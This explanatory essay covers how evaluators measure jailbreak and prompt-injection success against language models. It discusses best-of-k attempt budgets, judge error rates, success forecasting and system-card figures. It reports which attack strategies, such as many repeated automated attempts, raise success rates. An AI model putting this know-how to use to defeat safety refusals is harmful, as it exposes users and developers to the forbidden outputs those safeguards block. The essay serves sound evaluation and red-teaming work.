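Evaluators of language models also plot attack success against a budget, but the budget is usually the number of attempts per request and rarely a distance. Most of these tests concern jailbreaks, in which an attacker tries to make a model answer a request that it should refuse. The evaluator attacks the model with a set of such requests and uses a judge to decide whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model.

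### Why text has no agreed distance

A limit on distance works for images because a small enough change leaves the correct answer the same. In text, adding the single word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, and translation changes every word without changing the meaning. Researchers can count changed words, as in the early tests of spam filters, but a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any original. The attacker can reword the request freely, and succeeds if the response gives the forbidden help.

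Four quantities can take the place of distance:

- attempts, each of which ends in a response that the judge scores;
- queries, which also include the calls to the model that an attack uses to prepare an attempt;
- computation, usually measured in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a computer performs;
- how unusual the text is, measured by the probability that a reference language model gives it.

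The last is the most like a distance, because it limits the input itself. But it depends on the choice of reference model, and a fluent, ordinary-looking prompt may still be an attack. The other three limit the attacker's effort. A curve plotted against any of them shows how much effort a particular attack needs, so the curve can change when someone finds a more efficient attack.

### Success within k attempts

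The usual rule counts a request as broken if any of the first k attempts succeeds. "Attack success rate" is therefore a misleading name, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because it gives the share of requests that were broken, not the share of attacks that worked. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, then

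success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 and 98% with 400, although the model is no weaker on the last attempt than on the first.

A success on the third attempt still counts at the tenth, so the curve cannot fall, just as an image curve cannot fall once successes are carried forward. A rising curve is therefore not evidence that the test is sound, because it would rise even if the judge made its decisions at random.

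An evaluator can restore the check by running separate attacks with different limits, such as 10 and 100 attempts, each planned for its own limit. As with distance budgets, the best attack under the higher limit can't do worse than the best under the lower one. If measured success falls at the higher limit by more than chance would explain, the attack is using its extra attempts poorly.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as a success only if all k attempts succeed, so the curve cannot rise as k increases. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.9, the success rate after ten attempts is almost 100% under the usual rule and 35% under this one. The stricter rule measures how reliable an attack is, but the usual rule fits most safety questions better because one harmful response may be enough to do damage.

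Evaluators can estimate success at several values of k from one set of stored attempts. If s of M stored attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random k of them include a success is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 100 attempts, the chance for k = 10 is 19%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that this describes an attacker's search only if the attempts are genuinely different. In one part of its tests, the stored responses turned out to be a single attempt repeated. To detect this, the paper divides the number of distinct responses per request by the number of attempts. The typical result was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main tests. A deterministic model that received the same prompt 100 times would score 0.01.

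### Requests that never succeed

Suppose half the requests succeed with probability 0.1 per attempt and the other half never do. The success rate is 5% after one attempt, about 33% after ten and almost 50% after 100, and it never goes above 50%.

With an image classifier, a plateau like this would show that the attack had failed, because an unlimited attacker can always submit a picture from another class. With a language model, there is no guarantee that any prompt will produce the forbidden help, so the plateau may be correct, or the attack may be poor at the requests it failed on. If a different attack succeeds on some of those requests, the first attack was too weak. The check against chance level doesn't apply either, because a written response isn't a choice from a fixed number of classes.

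It is also hard to establish that a request never succeeds. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast success at large numbers of attempts from smaller tests. They assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the measured success within n attempts, their forecast for N attempts is

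S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α is small when many requests have probabilities close to zero, and the curve then rises slowly. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small α as fast growth, which contradicts their formula.)

The test of the method covered 159 requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Forecasts of success at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true probability, was wrong by 12.0 points on average. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, the simpler method assumes that every later attempt will fail too, so it tends to underestimate success.

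The beta distribution makes the opposite assumption, that every request can eventually succeed. In the example where half the requests never succeed, fitting it gives an α of about 0.3. It then forecasts a success rate of about 75% at 1,000 attempts, when the true figure is 50%. The accurate forecasts suggest that few requests in Feng and colleagues' tests were unbreakable, but the assumption could fail for a model with firmer refusals.

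### Why curves cross

The average success rate per attempt doesn't determine how success grows with more attempts. If 20% of requests always succeed and the others never do, success stays at 20% however many attempts the attacker makes. If every request succeeds with probability 0.2 on each independent attempt, success also starts at 20% but reaches 89% by the tenth attempt.

The ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, the ADV-LLM attack succeeded more often than Text Augmentation at one attempt but less often by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had a 75% success rate and Text Augmentation had 93%. An attacker who can automate many attempts would therefore choose the weaker attack if they relied on the single-attempt ranking.

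Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed a model's temperature, which controls how random its responses are. The success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The success rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

### Judging errors

A judge's false positives accumulate as the number of attempts per request grows. If the judge wrongly reports success in 1% of independent attempts, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 1% of requests after one attempt, 10% after ten and 63% after 100.

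Real judges can be much worse than this. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 279 responses. The judge flagged 15 of the 157 harmless responses (about 10%) and missed 18 of the 122 violations (about 15%). If false flags occurred independently at that rate, a model that never produced a violation would show a 63% attack success rate after ten attempts. Missed violations matter less as attempts accumulate, because the judge has to catch only one of several. Errors in pooled results therefore mostly make the model look less safe than it is.

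The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. A judge that consistently misreads responses to one kind of request would add a fixed amount to the success rate, not an amount that grows with the number of attempts. An evaluator can tell which is happening by having people check flagged responses at both small and large numbers of attempts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses to attacks and found that four widely used judges agreed with those labels little more often than chance. This result exaggerates how badly the judges do on ordinary responses, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals that any judge should recognize. The finding is still serious because the flagged responses determine a pooled success rate.

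The paper then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack that relied on repeated sampling fell from first place to last. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also corrected for false alarms but found that repeated sampling remained highly effective.

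When a request has several flagged responses, multiplying by precision ignores the extra ones, while the 2025 paper estimated the chance that at least one was genuine. At 50% precision, a request with one flagged response has a 50% chance of being truly broken, but one with four has a 94% chance if the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

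The definition of success can matter even more than the error rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests. One judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another, a language model, scored whether the response was specific and convincing. For one attack, the success rate was 96.0% under the first judge and 2.7% under the second. The first judge could count a response as a success even if it gave no harmful help. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses examined only restated the request in English.

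### Comparing different protocols

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first was scored on the best of 392 responses per request, and the second on a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so we can't tell from the two scores which attack is better.

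Repeating the request is a strong baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature and recorded 83% success. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single response to the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 attacks, which had about 50 tries. The studies' judges were not identical, so the 5-point difference between repetition and the best attack is only a rough guide, but most of that attack's apparent advantage over a single response may have come from the extra tries.

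The choice of requests can also inflate the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A model that answers a harmless request has not failed, so harmless requests distort the rate in the same way as mislabelled images.

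Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing the number of responses each attack could use:

| Responses allowed per request | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| One for DeepInception, up to 25 for Rewriting | 32% | 64% |
| Up to five for each | 66% | 16% |

The change also reduced Rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not fully explain the reversal. Equal numbers of responses don't mean equal effort either, because Rewriting makes extra calls to the model to prepare and check its prompts.

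### Success against computation

Measuring the budget in computation makes it possible to compare attacks that have different kinds of access to the model. An attacker with a copy of the model can do a lot of work on it before submitting a prompt, and a count of submitted prompts would omit that work. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) therefore counts internal passes through the model as well as generated responses, and plots success against total FLOPs for a Llama 2 model under six defenses. It also reports FLOPs, time and responses per successful attack.

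Those averages cover only successful runs, so they have the same problem as distances averaged over successes. Suppose an attack uses 1 unit of computation on each of 50 requests where it succeeds and 10 units on each of 50 where it fails. The average over successes is 1 unit, but the attack used 550 units to get 50 successes, or 11 units per success. A curve of the success rate over all requests, including failed runs in the denominator, avoids this problem.

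### System cards

AI developers describe tests of new models in documents called system cards. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a card for Claude Opus 4.6 that gives success rates at several numbers of attempts. The tests concern prompt injection, in which material that a model reads while working, such as a web page, contains an attacker's instructions. VentureBeat reports these figures from the card:

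| Setting | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer's graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | not reported by VentureBeat | 57.1% |
| Coding in a restricted environment | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows that a success rate at a single budget can leave out much of the result. It also suggests that some test cases were much harder to break than others. If every case had a 17.8% chance of breaking on each attempt and attempts were independent, success would reach 86% by the tenth attempt and nearly 100% by the 200th. The measured rate was 78.6%, so about a fifth of the cases were never broken, assuming the rate counts cases broken at least once.

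The zero success rates for coding are encouraging, but they are hard to interpret without the sample size. If the test had only 200 attempts in total, the true success rate per attempt could still be about 1.5%. If it had 200 attempts on each of many cases, the average rate is probably much lower.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, states that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. To compare the models against a persistent attacker, readers need the attack success rates at each number of attempts, because two models that have the same rate at one attempt may differ widely at 200.

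### What a report should fix

Before testing, an evaluator should settle four things and publish them with the curve:

- **Attempts.** State the limit, when the attack stops, the model's temperature and other settings, and any extra queries or computation. Run the unaltered requests with the same number of attempts as a baseline.
- **Judge.** Give its version, instructions and threshold for success, with its error rates against human labels for each attack and model. Where possible, use a different judge from the one that guided the attack, which may have learned to please its own judge.
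- **Prompt set.** Publish the requests where it is safe to do so, explain how they were chosen, and define which responses would count as violations.
- **Pooling.** State whether a request counts when any attempt succeeds or only when all do, or whether the rate is an average over single attempts.

The number of requests also limits precision. With 50 requests and a success rate of 50%, the 95% interval extends about 14 percentage points either way. More attempts per request won't narrow it much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of requests. Evaluators should therefore compare models or attacks on the same requests, as with images. If they also publish the judge's verdict on every attempt, readers can apply either pooling rule and compare results at any number of attempts up to the limit.
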